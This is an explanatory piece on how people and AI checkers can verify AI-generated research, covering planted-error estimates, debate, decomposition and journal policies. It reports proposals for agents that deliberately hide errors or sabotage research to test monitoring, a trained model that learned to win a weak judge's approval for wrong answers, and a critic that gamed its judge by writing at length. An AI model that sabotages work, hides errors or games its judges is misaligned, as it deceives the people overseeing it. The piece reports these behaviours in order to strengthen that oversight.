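Suppose a company plants 50 errors in a set of AI-written papers. Its reviewers find 15 of them, which is 30%, along with 12 real errors. If the reviewers also found 30% of the real errors, the papers contained about

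12 / 0.30 = 40

real errors, and 28 of them are still there. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

The estimate is rough. With only 50 planted errors, the reviewers' true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, which would put the number of real errors between 27 and 63. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers are half as likely to find real errors, there are about 80. If reviewers can't see a certain kind of error at all, the method will estimate that no errors of that kind exist.

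For this reason, planted errors should resemble the errors the organisation worries about. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from other agents, tries to catch them. This would show which kinds of error go undetected and how serious they are. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's normal monitoring detects it. To test an audit of work records, a company could plant an invented dataset and see whether the auditors discover that it has no source.

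Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, and someone must keep an exact list so that every error can be removed before anyone uses the papers. Regular planted errors might also keep reviewers alert to flaws they would otherwise rarely see, although nobody seems to have tested this in peer review.

### Checkers with different blind spots

AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so an obvious alternative to adding more of them is to combine them with human reviewers, but this can also work less well than expected.

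*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long documents and deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the better answer would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The best method of choosing between them, based on how confident each was, reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

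The raters in that study were not specialists, and a scientist reviewing work in their own field should have more to add. Still, the result suggests that different checkers help most when each produces something others can confirm. If a program finds two identical blots or an empty data file, people can check the finding directly instead of weighing the program's confidence against an expert's.

For catching flaws, the most useful way for checkers to differ is in the evidence they examine. Image software, a rerun of the code and an expert's reading of the design can each catch flaws that the others cannot. Adding checkers also produces more false alarms. If three independent checkers each catch half of the flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound work, together they catch about 88% of the flaws and wrongly flag about 14% of sound work.

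Checkers should also record their verdicts before they confer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which some AI judges discussed a question in groups. When the judges were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. In mixed groups, the minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

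### Limits on volume

All of these checks become harder to sustain as output grows. FARS took about two and a half hours to produce each paper. At eight hours per check, one person would need more than 1,300 hours to check 166 papers, about three times as long as the system took to write them.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried limiting submissions directly. It received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October it introduced a limit for every submitter, which it described as a stopgap. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, gives the details: each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers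 count towards the total.

The cap did not immediately reduce the total. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October. This is unsurprising because 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach that number within the cap. A paper mill with hundreds of customers could also spread its papers among their accounts. But the cap stops one person with an AI agent from submitting a hundred papers, and it gives people a reason not to waste a submission on a weak one. It therefore partly restores the deterrent to weak submissions that AI has removed in Achim's model of peer review.

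Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time human moderators have, when it should depend on how much science is being done. A cap does treat productive and careless laboratories alike. An AI company could avoid much of this problem by limiting how many results it relies on rather than how many its agents produce. If its staff can properly check 25 results a week, the agents could still produce 250, but the company would label the other 225 as unchecked and base no important decisions on them.

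### Debate

The measures so far allocate limited human attention. Scalable oversight tries to let people check more work with the same attention. One such method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them.

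This addresses a weakness of peer review, which is that reviewers trust the author and see only the author's side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, than with a debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

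Carro and colleagues found a similar difference in experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, then chose again after reading an exchange between AI systems:

| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

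The debate helped, but its readers were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong half the time. On a related topic that wasn't debated, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

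*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, with or without an AI critic. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and it rejected few additional right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them.

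This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. But the study also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of several rounds of argument. A journal could therefore try a single round, in which an AI critic raises specific objections and a human reviewer verifies each one.

Debate may also reduce the risk that training for approval produces errors that reviewers miss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticise solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the model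 trained on the correct answers.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for longer arguments. In early experiments, it won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle flaw in a research paper.

Research is also harder to debate than a maths problem with a known answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses an AI agent's social-science project as its motivating example and discusses obfuscated arguments. These are so long and complicated that an honest opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step. One recent protocol avoids them, but only for problems that split into sufficiently stable parts. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank debate against other oversight methods for agents in real use.

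Debate can't expose invented data that neither side can see. Suppose two AI systems argue about a drug trial whose patient records are unavailable. The critic can object that nobody has shown the records, but it could say the same about an honest trial, so the judge learns nothing. If the records were available, one short objection might be enough to expose the fabrication, as with the empty sensor file.

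### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a judgement into smaller parts that people or AI systems can check separately. For a research paper, one checker might confirm that the references exist, another might rerun the code, and a third might decide whether the sample was large enough. This addresses two problems. Reviewers lack time, and those who are asked only to "review this paper" tend to overlook checks that take a minute.

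Xu and colleagues tested a version of this on the questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. The model divided each question into parts, answered them, sent the parts it identified as difficult to a person, and then combined the answers. Human accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on one set of factual questions, 18 on very hard academic questions and 25 on questions about long texts. It did not improve on three sets of questions about deception.

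The method seems to have failed there because, when the model split the task, the parts left out what the person was supposed to judge. They covered a conversation's topic, but not whether the AI system in it was behaving suspiciously. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes this as the purpose of the evaluation disappearing. The test used only 191 questions and a fairly small model, so a better way of dividing the task might work.

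Reviewers who divide up the checking can miss duplicated figures. If 40 people each inspected one of a paper's 40 image panels, none of them could notice that two panels were identical. Paper mills create the same problem when they reuse images across papers. Any plan to divide up the checking therefore needs someone, or some software, to compare the parts.

Some parts also remain hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that methods of this kind usually assume a person can judge each part correctly, but people may not be able to judge, for example, how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to another. Someone must then combine the answers, which is difficult when several depend on the same assumption. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory research, even if they divided it into many small tasks and listened to AI systems debate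 it.

Like debate, decomposition has trouble with data that nobody can trace. One checker might confirm that the average in the text matches the table, another that the table matches the spreadsheet, and a third that the code runs. All three could be right even if someone invented the spreadsheet, so the list of things to check has to include whether the measurements took place.

### What journals and AI companies had adopted by late 2026

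Journals have adopted detection software more widely than other checks. STM (2026), a trade association for academic publishers, reports that the industry now screens millions of submissions with detection systems and specialist staff. Requesting underlying data, as at Anaesthesia, or rerunning authors' code, as at the American Journal of Political Science, applies the process-focused approach more directly. Planted errors still seem to be mainly a research method.

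Rules that ask authors to report how they used AI are more common. Over 3,500 journals require this, but most papers in which researchers suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy, according to The Scientist. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026), an editorial, announced the journal's updated rules on AI use and disclosure on 2 December 2026. A disclosure describes the process, but it comes from the author, and a journal usually can't verify it.

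arXiv has also made authors answerable for AI output that they didn't check. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for anyone whose paper contains clear evidence of this, with a further condition on later submissions. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv gave examples, including invented references and a leftover note from a model telling the author to fill in real numbers from the experiments. Such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper," he wrote, as 404 Media reported. CERN Courier (2026) calls it a "one-strike rule."

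That reasoning is sound, since an author who left such a note in a table probably didn't check the table either. But the rule catches only people careless enough to leave traces, and it encourages others to remove them. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

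AI companies publish more about how much research their agents do than about how well people check it. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI report measures such as staff productivity and how often people intervene in agents' work, but that neither has set a level for these measures at which it would slow down. Both companies are certified under an international standard for managing AI, which covers whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand the work.

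Both have also committed to placing outside auditors inside the company with meaningful access. This could make deep audits possible if the auditors can choose what to examine and see the original records. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published safety regime for leading AI models that required staff to show they understood AI-generated work before development continued. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods, such as debate, in production.
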